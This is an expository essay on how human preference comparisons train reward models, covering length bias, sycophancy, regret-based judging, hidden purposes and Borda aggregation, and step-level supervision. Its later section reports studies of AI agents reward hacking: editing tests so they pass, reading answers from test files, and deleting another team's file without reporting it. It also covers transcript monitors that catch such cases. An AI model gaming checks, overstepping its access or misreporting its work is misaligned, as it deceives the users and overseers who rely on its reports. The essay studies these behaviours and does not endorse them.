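Researchers disagree about how much judges favour long answers, and the effect varies with the data. In the comparisons analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to medical questions were systematically longer, and that preferred answers tended to do worse on the measures most important for safety. If those judges wanted safe advice, their choices did not reliably reflect that goal.

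But expert judges' choices can follow quality closely. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, with versions produced at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared versions, their rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. When lawyers instead scored the work against a list of criteria, the correlation was 0.15.

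A longer answer can also contain more of what the reader needs, so developers who treat all length as bias can make reward models less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two methods for weakening the link between length and score made reward models worse at predicting choices. Failures more than doubled on requests where length mattered and annotators favoured the longer answer.

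*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people stated in a survey with what they rewarded when they rated answers. They rewarded length most, although the survey had never mentioned it. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less, so part of the effect is a lasting difference between people. There was no detectable link between what people requested in a conversation and how much they rewarded length in that same conversation. This pattern looks more like a general taste than a purpose, which would change from task to task, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a link.

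The user with a reading slot wants brevity itself, but the same user may need the costs next week, when writing for the board. An assistant that has stored "likes short answers" may then leave them out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this by telling language models that a user preferred short answers. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small older model, fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of items critical to the user's decision that it included fell from 88% to 70%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that share fell less, from 96% to 89%. The models cut far more of the optional items than of the critical ones, though the researchers had expected them to cut both alike. So the purpose of the answer had some effect on what the models cut, but they still left out items the user needed.

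### Agreement with the user

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. A common explanation is that judges reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is a fault only if the user's claim deserves a challenge. They had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

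For each dataset, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The table gives this gap in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

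Much of the overall gap is not evidence that judges like flattery, because agreement with a valid claim helps anyone who wants to know whether they are right. The 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena is harder to explain this way. If someone who has treated a friend badly asks whether they did the right thing, agreement may comfort them, but it won't help them repair the friendship.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests two reasons why a judge might choose the agreeable answer over the true one. The agreeable answer may feel more supportive, even to a judge who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the judge may share the belief and mistake the wrong answer for the right one. The second judge wants the truth, like Sam with the wasabi. If shared beliefs explain much of the effect, it should be strongest where people judge answers to their own requests. Voters in Chatbot Arena do that, but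 annotators in Community Alignment also start their own conversations, and the gap there is slightly negative, so authorship can't be the whole explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference may come from how each project presents the task, since Chatbot Arena invites people to vote for what they like, while Community Alignment was set up to study people's values.

### Rewards so far or good decisions

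Even judges who think only about the goal can apply it in different ways. Researchers have studied this using stretches of behaviour, such as a few moves in a game, where the goal is to score points and each event is worth a known number. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared two formulas for how people judge these stretches.

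The usual formula uses the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards during the stretch:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The alternative uses regret, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available:

regret = sum over all steps of (V*(s) − Q*(s, a))

Here V*(s) is the total reward a perfect player could expect from situation s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the total they could expect if they first take action a. A stretch of only best moves has zero regret. Either quantity can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, with a minus sign in front of regret because less regret is better.

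Suppose one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another has just avoided a crash but got scraped. The first car has the higher partial return, because the second loses points for the scrape and the first hasn't crashed yet. Most people would say the second car was driven better, and it has the lower regret.

A gamble shows why the choice of formula affects what comparisons can reveal. A player can play safe and get 0 points, or take a risk with an even chance of winning some points or losing 10. If a win is worth 11 points, the risk averages 0.5 points and the player should take it. If a win is worth 9, the risk averages −0.5 and the player should play safe.

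| What the judge sees | Partial return | Regret if a win pays 11 | Regret if a win pays 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, win | 11 or 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safe | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Risk, loss | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |

A judge who goes by partial return and makes no mistakes ranks the win first, the safe play second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so no number of these comparisons can show whether the player should take the risk. A judge who goes by regret ranks both risky plays, the win and the loss, above the safe play if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9.

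In theory, slips would help someone observing the first judge, because people make fewer of them when the gap is wider. The standard Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the judge would pick the safe play over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. Nobody collects enough comparisons of one pair to tell those rates apart.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret always reveal which actions are best. Comparisons made by partial return can fail to do so, whether or not the judges make mistakes. For example, suppose a player loses one point per move until reaching a goal. Adding two points to every move makes wandering forever the best strategy. But it raises the partial returns of two equally long stretches of play by the same amount, so the predicted choices between them don't change. The proof for regret depends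 on judges being able to recognise good decisions, which is doubtful when they know less than the player.

When a judge compares two complete answers to a single request, the two formulas are mostly equivalent. They differ when an assistant takes many steps. For example, one assistant might guess a missing cost figure and happen to be right, while another looks it up. A judge who looks only at results has no reason to prefer the assistant that looked it up.

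### Trying to change how people judge

If people don't judge in the way a developer's formula assumes, the developer can change the formula or try to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, latest version April 2026) reports an attempt to change how people judge. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for most moves, picks up coins and earns 50 points at its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Because the researchers had taught everyone the point values, they could calculate which path each formula favoured.

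They tried three ways of getting people to judge paths by partial return or regret. Some participants saw each path's partial return or regret on the screen but were not told to use it. Others learned to calculate one of the two, practised with feedback and then judged paths by it. The third method changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judging by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judging by regret. Each method had a control group, and the table gives the share of choices that matched the formula.

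| Method | People per group | Formula | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation on screen | 39 to 43 | partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | | regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | 9 | partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
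| | | regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the calculation moved their choices towards either formula, regret or partial return, but a developer can do this only if they already know the goal. Training also worked for both formulas in the game where people had learned the method. In a new game with different rewards, training in regret made no difference. Participants trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired. Rewording the question helped only with partial return. In every control group, regret already matched more choices than partial return did, so there was less room to push people towards it.

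Training people to follow a formula didn't always help a program learn their goal. Participants trained in partial return, which favors the path with the higher score so far, made choices that fitted the formula much better. Yet the goals a program learned from those choices led to worse play than the goals it learned from the control group. The researchers attribute this to the formula's failure to identify the goal. The trained participants also had doubts about the formula. When asked how often they agreed with it, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, while people trained in regret averaged 6.3 for their own rule.

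In these experiments, small groups played simple games with a goal the experimenters supplied. The results show that wording and training can change how people apply a goal they have been given, but not that either can get people to choose by goals of their own.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

Regret compares each action with the best available, assuming that the system will act perfectly afterwards. Judges might not assume that. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. A judge who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while one who expects it to swerve will prefer the inland road, even though both want the car to arrive quickly and safely.

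To test whether such beliefs affect choices, the researchers recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car obey the law and overtake safely. Another saw it drift between lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair showed faster driving that would be more dangerous if the car made a mistake. After attention checks and some random removals to equalize the groups, 46 people remained in each.

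People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the control group didn't differ significantly from either group, and the analysis used only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident. Still, a single video changed the choices of people who presumably all wanted safe and efficient driving. An observer who didn't know about the video might conclude that the people who saw the crash cared more about safety.

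A user of the report-writing assistant may have similar doubts if it got several figures wrong last month. A user preparing the report for the board may then choose A, the version without costs, and add the costs by hand. That choice reflects the user's distrust of the assistant's arithmetic. If the assistant has since improved, it would learn from that choice to leave out figures it could now get right.

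Dandekar and colleagues also simulated judges with different beliefs about how often a clumsy agent would move at random as it crossed a grid with cliffs. The agent generally did best when the judge's belief was accurate. When it moved at random half the time, it averaged −7.4 points with a judge who knew this and −8.5 with one who expected no random moves. But when it moved at random a tenth of the time, it did better with a judge who expected no random moves (3.1) than with one whose belief was accurate (1.5).

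### What better instructions can mend

Instructions are most likely to help when judges know the goal but apply the wrong standard. A developer could replace "Which report do you prefer?" with "Which report would better help the board decide?" The delivery game experiment suggests that such a change can help, though its effect may be modest and depends on the wording. Merker and colleagues also got better answers when the robot told people which feature to focus on.

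Judges with false beliefs need information. Telling them to choose the true answer won't help if they share the user's mistake, but showing them a reliable source beside the two answers might. For false beliefs about the assistant, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about its known limitations and regularly showing them examples of its current work. The examples have to be representative, because a company that showed only the successes would be manipulating its judges.

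Fatigue and haste are harder to fix with instructions. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing language models, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully, and that faster models may seem more reliable. A site can ask people to read everything, but longer instructions also tire them. The usual safeguard, checking whether judges agree, may not catch the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may all be biased in the same direction. Shorter shifts would probably help more, as would recording how long each judge had been working.

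An instruction can also remove the evidence a developer wants. If a company tells its judges to ignore length, their choices no longer show which of them needed a short report. If it tells them to prefer complete answers, they will pick B over A even for the user with a reading slot. It would be better to tell them to choose whichever draft serves the user's purpose, but an annotator who sees only "make this ten-page report shorter" cannot follow that instruction.

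## What is lost when the purpose behind a comparison is not recorded

Suppose a company has solved all of these problems. Every judge knows what the shorter report is for and always chooses the draft that serves that purpose better. The company still stores only the request, the two drafts and the choice. Some judges had the reading slot in mind and others had the board in mind, but the dataset doesn't show which purpose was behind each choice.

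### How two purposes become one ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context formally. They write the value of an output as u(a, z), where a is the output and z is the hidden context, here the judge's purpose. A judge picks a over b if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), and picks at random if the two are equal. The dataset then shows only an average over the purposes:

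p(a, b) = probability, over all values of z, that the judge picks a over b

A reward model has to give each output one score without knowing z, so it has to merge the purposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary training merges them by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks outputs by the average rate at which each beats the others.

Suppose 60% of judges have the reading slot in mind and rank the drafts A, B, C, while 40% have the board in mind and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each draft beats each rival, and the sum of those rates for each draft. Averaging the rates would give the same order.

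| Draft | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The reward model learns the order B, A, C, which no judge holds. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40 but still ranks second, because every judge prefers B to C.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of the Borda result. Training settles when, for every output, its average win rate predicted from the scores equals its average win rate in the data. An output's predicted rate rises with its score, so the output with the higher actual rate must end up with the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each output. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, which can make the ranking worse.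 Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about models that score outputs by a weighted sum of fixed features. In some cases, such a model ranks output A above output B even though every judge prefers B.

Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks outputs by how many rivals they beat, which is called the Copeland rule. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the model learns the reading-slot order, A, B, C. The 40% of judges who had the board in mind have no effect on this ranking.

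The Borda order also depends on which drafts the developers show, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this remains true with unlimited data. In the example, if C makes up less than a fifth of the drafts in the comparisons and A and B share the rest equally, A comes first instead of B. Using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues estimated that a different mix of options could change the Borda ranking in 20% of cases. As Halpern and colleagues note, language models often generate many near-copies of one answer, so the mix may have little to do with what people prefer.

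B could still be a sensible compromise. With the scores used earlier (2, 1 and 0 for the reading slot, 0, 2 and 1 for the board), the average value to the judges is 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so B is best on average. But if the slot is tight and those judges value the drafts at 3, 1 and 0, A's average rises to 1.8 and A is best. Judges who make no mistakes choose the same way in both cases, so no method can distinguish the cases from the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons with hidden context cannot in general reveal which output has the highest average value. They give the example of a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This saves the majority a little time but deprives the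 others of information they badly need.

Hidden context does less damage when it only adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every output, because the learned order then usually matches the order of average values. A purpose affects outputs differently, since it makes the costs more valuable for the board and less valuable for the reading slot.

Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If all the judges with the reading slot in mind falsely chose C over B, the scores would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so their favourite, A, would come first.

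Siththaranjan and colleagues used the HH-RLHF dataset to show what happens when comparisons made for different purposes are merged. Judges had picked the more helpful reply in half of the dataset and the less harmful reply in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data, without labels showing which half each comparison came from. They then used the models to score pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into producing harmful material. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%.

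They also trained models that give each output a range of scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded affects the choices. In one version, the outputs explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer can therefore use this measure to detect that a purpose is missing, but not which one. Detection still has some practical value, because when another version ranked replies by the low end of their range, it preferred the harmful reply in 13.4% of pairs and judged helpfulness no less accurately than before.

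### What the win rates leave open

The Borda result concerns the scores, but a developer could keep the win rates instead. Pukdee and colleagues call the full set of win rates, for every request and pair of outputs, the conditional preference distribution. Bradley-Terry scores capture this distribution only if one score per output can account for every win rate. In the example, A beats B and C equally often, so B and C would need the same score, yet B beats C every time. Scores therefore can't reproduce the two groups' combined win rates, although they could reproduce the ranking of either group alone.

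Training therefore finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that developers show more often. If they show all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.30 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

| Pair | Judges who choose the first draft | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the total for each draft right and every single pair wrong, and for A against B it predicts the wrong winner.

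Pukdee and colleagues also found that Bradley-Terry scores always capture the win rates if the winning and losing outputs come from two independent sources. A company can arrange this by having one program write good replies and another write bad ones, but the scores then reflect the company's own idea of a good reply. In a summary for general readers, they add that learning is faster when preferences are clear and the comparisons connect the different responses well, but faster learning doesn't separate purposes that are already combined in the win rates.

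We can know the win rates exactly and still not know why judges disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes lasting differences between judges, random wavering by each judge, and forced choices by judges who have no preference. Any of these could explain why A beats B 60 times in 100. The table works out three extreme cases and assumes that judges without a preference pick at random.

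| Explanation of the 60–40 split | Two different judges disagree | One judge, asked twice, disagrees | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always want A, 40% always want B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Every judge picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always want A, 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The first column of percentages is the same throughout, so collecting more anonymous votes doesn't help. Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking the same judge twice measures lasting disagreement, that a "no preference" option measures missing preferences, and that a developer needs both to tell these apart from wavering. A company might respond to each differently, by averaging out wavering, personalising for lasting disagreement, and asking again where people have no preference. In simulations, a rule that used only forced choices did little better than chance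 at picking the right response.

Repeated questions have a weakness when the hidden context is a purpose, because the method assumes that whatever makes judges differ stays the same between the two questions. A user who shortens one report for a meeting and the next for a board would have good reasons to answer differently, but the method would count this as inconsistency.

### Knowing which judge made which choice

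A company can do better by recording which choices came from the same person, even if it never learns the purposes behind them. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per judge can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per judge can reveal how many judges of each type there are, under mild assumptions about the structure of their preferences.

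Shirali and colleagues studied how much such information helps when the aim is one assistant that serves all types of user as well as possible on average. They prove that nobody can learn the right ranking from anonymous choices, even when judges make mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes. Under that formula, a gap of four points gives a 98% chance of a win and a gap of eight points gives 99.97%, so a judge who cares twice as much has almost the same effect on the win rates.

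If the company links each choice to others by the same person, it can estimate how much judges differ on a pair and partly correct for this. If it has a choice from every type of user on every pair, it can find the right answer by keeping only the pairs on which all types agreed. This works because the odds of independent choices multiply. Suppose half the judges have the board in mind and half have the reading slot in mind. Board judges favour B over A by two points, or odds of 7.4 to 1, and slot judges favour A by one point, or odds of 0.37 to 1 for B. Unanimous choices of B will then outnumber unanimous choices of A by about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about one point, the sum of the two gaps (2 − 1).

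The company discards every comparison on which the judges disagree, although those are the ones where their purposes conflict. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of judge, this is unavoidable for methods that train the assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They tested the approach by simulating users who liked long, short or medium-length conversations. Reward models trained on anonymous choices agreed with the true average preference in 89.6% of cases, and those trained on unanimous choices did so in 93.9%. The company could instead train a reward model for each type and average their scores. This uses all the data, but it takes more resources and requires the company to know each judge's type.

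A company could also ask each user to make the same comparison several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many repetitions the company would need to rank AI models by their average value to users. Halving the gap between two models at least quadruples that number with a simple method but adds only a fixed number with better methods, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate. Even so, few datasets have nearly enough repetitions. Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes were rarely about the same task.

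### Supplying the purpose

The most direct remedy is to tell the reward model what the output is for. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split preference prediction into two steps. The system first selects a context, such as the purpose, and then predicts which output is better in that context. In their model, an output's value depends on the user's intent, which the request only partly describes.

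The split also divides up the error. Let Δ be the true score gap between two outputs in the true context. The error in the final prediction is at most

| Δ − gap predicted in the true context | + | gap predicted in the true context − gap predicted in the assumed context |

Suppose the report is for the board, and B is really two points better than A for that purpose. A model given this purpose predicts a gap of 1.5 points, so the first part of the error is 0.5. Without that information, suppose the model treats the report as meant for the reading slot and predicts that B is one point worse. The second part of the error is then 2.5, and the total is 3 points. In this case, telling the model that the report is for the board would reduce the error much more than improving its predictions about boards.

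To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to create over 20,000 paired examples. Each pair has one request, two replies and two contexts that reverse which reply is better. In one pair, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The reply about vitamins and history is better for a nutrition class, and the reply about sales is better for a business competition. Without the context, a person can only guess which reply is better. In a small check, people who saw the context agreed with the intended answer at least 95% of the time.

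The researchers also trained a small model on such examples and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo and other models of the time. The table shows how often two of the models agreed with the recorded preferences.

| Test | Small trained model, without and with context | GPT-4 Turbo, without and with context |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals, context states what matters | 51.1% → 98.5% | 50.2% → 90.1% |
| Reversals, context describes the situation | 51.1% → 96.2% | 50.0% → 74.8% |
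| Chatbot Arena, context guessed from the request and replies | 77.2% → 78.1% | 72.0% → 77.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context written after seeing the choice | 77.2% → 90.9% | 72.0% → 85.8% |

The large gains on the reversals show that a model that has a purpose can use it on examples where nothing else matters. GPT-4 Turbo gained much less from a description of the situation than from a statement of what mattered, probably because it had to work out what the situation required. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a guessed context helped the small model very little.

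Some models mostly ignored the context. An eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still agreed with the usual preference 86.5% of the time on one dataset when Pitis and colleagues told it to favour bad answers. Today's models are far more capable, but it is still worth testing whether they use the context, because recording the purpose in the data doesn't help if the reward model ignores it.

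### Varying the purpose separately from the request

Recording the purpose also helps little if each purpose always comes with the same kind of request. Suppose users writing for a board only ask for shorter financial reports, and users who need to read something aloud in a fixed time only ask for shorter project updates. Even given both the purpose and the request, a model can't distinguish whether the costs belong in the short version because it is for the board or because it is a financial report. It therefore has no basis for deciding whether to include the costs when someone wants to read a financial report aloud.

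Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this problem with methods from causal inference, the study of how to find causes from data. They treat the request and the two replies like a treatment in a medical trial, and the choice like the patient's outcome. A developer wants to know what the judge would have chosen with different texts or a different objective. Three assumptions are enough to answer this from ordinary data:

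- The recorded choice is the one the person would make if shown those texts.
- No unrecorded factor affects both which texts people see and which they prefer.
- Every combination of texts has some chance of appearing.

Nobody can collect every combination of texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the last assumption with a weaker one, that a limited set of features, such as topic, accuracy and length, contains everything about the texts that affects preference. The data then only has to include every combination of features. If judges have different objectives, it has to include each combination under each objective.

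Users who write their own requests often break the second assumption. For example, medical experts ask about specialised topics and also prefer technical answers. If a developer doesn't record who is an expert, the data will make it look as if everyone who asks about a specialised topic wants jargon.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how reward models perform when the objective behind a comparison is tied to the type of request. In HH-RLHF, people who judged helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests for help, while people who judged harmlessness saw attempts to get harmful material. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels showing how each pair would fare under the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the objective matched the type of request, from half the time to always. Every reward model received the objective as an input.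 When the two had always matched in training, all three model designs scored just under 55% on mismatched examples, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved with more mismatches in the training data, and with a design that had a separate output for each objective and discouraged reliance on the type of request.

Milder correlations also do harm. In another experiment, the true preference depended on how truthful a reply was and how well it followed instructions. When these two features had a correlation of 0.6 in training, reward models were right 67.8% of the time on similar data but 59.7% on data where the correlation was negative. The two features have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset the researchers drew on.

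To learn how the board's purpose affects judges' choices, a company should have some judges compare drafts of the financial report for a board and others compare the same drafts for a reading slot. It should do the same with the project update. Assigning the purposes at random would be best, because differences between the judges would then be unlikely to explain the difference in their choices.

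### Whether the comparison still reveals the purpose

A comparison reveals a user's purpose only when somebody infers it from the choice. If a company assigns purposes at random, it knows them before any judge chooses. The comparison then shows how to serve a purpose, such as how many extra pages a board would accept to have the costs included, but not what any real user wants the report for. If users write the purpose into the request, their words reveal it, though they may not state it well.

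Inferring a judge's purpose from the judge's choice can be circular. In the Chatbot Arena test, the small model's accuracy was 90.9% when GPT-4 had seen the judge's choice before writing the context and 78.1% when it had not. A context written after a judge picks B may contain little more than the fact that the judge wanted something like B. Pitis and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the context simply names the preferred reply and prediction is perfect only because the answer is already given.

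Pitis and colleagues avoided this in a further experiment by inferring the purpose from some choices and using it to predict others. GPT-4 Turbo simulated five users with different profiles and made choices for each. Given a few of those choices, it then wrote a description of the user, which the small model used to predict choices on new requests.

| What the model had | Choices predicted correctly |
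|---|---|
| No profile | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

With 32 choices, the inferred profile gave about 85% of the benefit of the true one. This is good evidence for the optimists' view that a pattern of comparisons can reveal something that carries over to new requests. But the same model simulated the users and described them, and the better reply in each example depended on the context. Unlike a lasting profile, a purpose may also apply to only one report, and a user who needs something to read aloud on Thursday won't make 32 choices with that purpose in mind.

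Comparisons can also cast doubt on a recorded purpose. If a user has written "for a board decision" but keeps choosing A, perhaps the board already has the costs or the user has changed their mind about what the report is for. Even a correct statement of purpose may leave out limits such as confidentiality.

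## Whether judging plans and steps reveals more than judging results

An intention covers means as well as ends, so two assistants can deliver the same finished work without serving the user equally well. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by acting on a computer, to fix a program until all its tests pass. One agent finds the error and corrects it. Another edits the tests so that they no longer check the faulty part. Both report that every test passes, so a judge who compares only the reports has no reason to prefer the first agent. Comparing results can reveal the difference if the results include the changed files. But some methods, such as pasting a confidential report into an outside website, leave no trace in the files either.

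### How often agents cheat

Researchers call the second agent's behaviour reward hacking. Efroni (2026) defines it in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent", and warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting it. The most recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's rates with others from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

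| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Anyone who judged the work by the amount of free space would have been satisfied.

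A pass mark can hide cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises and checked the record of every run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files. Stern warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning.

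Accepting work based on its results can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any other agent's work, 33% cheated. Of those who then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too.

To catch such behaviour, evaluators read the record of how the agent worked. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to check each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions for steps that went beyond the task's scope or broke its rules. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. An agent's own account of its work is less reliable than such a record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent evaluator METR, lists 44 cases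 in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both went too far and was deceptive in some way.

In the tests, though, the designers had decided in advance what counted as cheating, so the rates measure how much a result can hide about limits that somebody already knows. Most research on step-by-step feedback doesn't address the harder question of whether a judge who sees the work can teach a system limits that nobody has written down.

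### Feedback on each step

Researchers developed process supervision, or feedback on each step, mainly for mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. An early study of grade-school problems found that feedback on steps and feedback on answers produced about the same final performance. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, much more human feedback and a harder problem set, MATH.

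The researchers had a model based on GPT-4 write its solutions one line at a time. People then marked each line as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for lines that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. If the numerator is x, then 5x = 2(3x − 7). The next line should be 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. If the model wrote 5x = 6x − 7 instead, a labeller would mark that line negative and stop, because the researchers wanted labels only up to the first mistake.

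The resulting dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues preferred solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random.

One reward model was trained on the step labels and another on whether the final answer was right. The step-trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, but if one step is at 0.10 instead, the score is 0.06.

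To compare the reward models, the researchers generated many solutions to each test problem and selected the one each model rated highest. The step-trained model's selections had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems. The answer-trained model did only slightly better than choosing the most common answer. On 234 newer questions from physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics competition papers, the step-trained model's selections were right 72.9% of the time, the answer-trained model's 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

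The comparison between the two reward models was unfair because they had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large step-trained model as a stand-in for human labellers and trained smaller models on identical solutions. The models trained with feedback on steps still did better, even when the same stand-in labelled the whole solutions and marked down right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Step feedback therefore helps by showing where a solution went wrong, as well as by exposing lucky answers.

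### Whether results can stand in for steps

Step labels are expensive, and enough results might make them unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this is often true. In their model, a task has H steps, and each step earns a reward that depends on the situation and the action taken. With process supervision, the learner sees every reward. With outcome supervision, it sees the same situations and actions but only the total:

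R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

The learner can then look for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. If two runs differ in only one step and their totals are 0.7 and 0.4, that step must have been worth 0.3 more in the first run.

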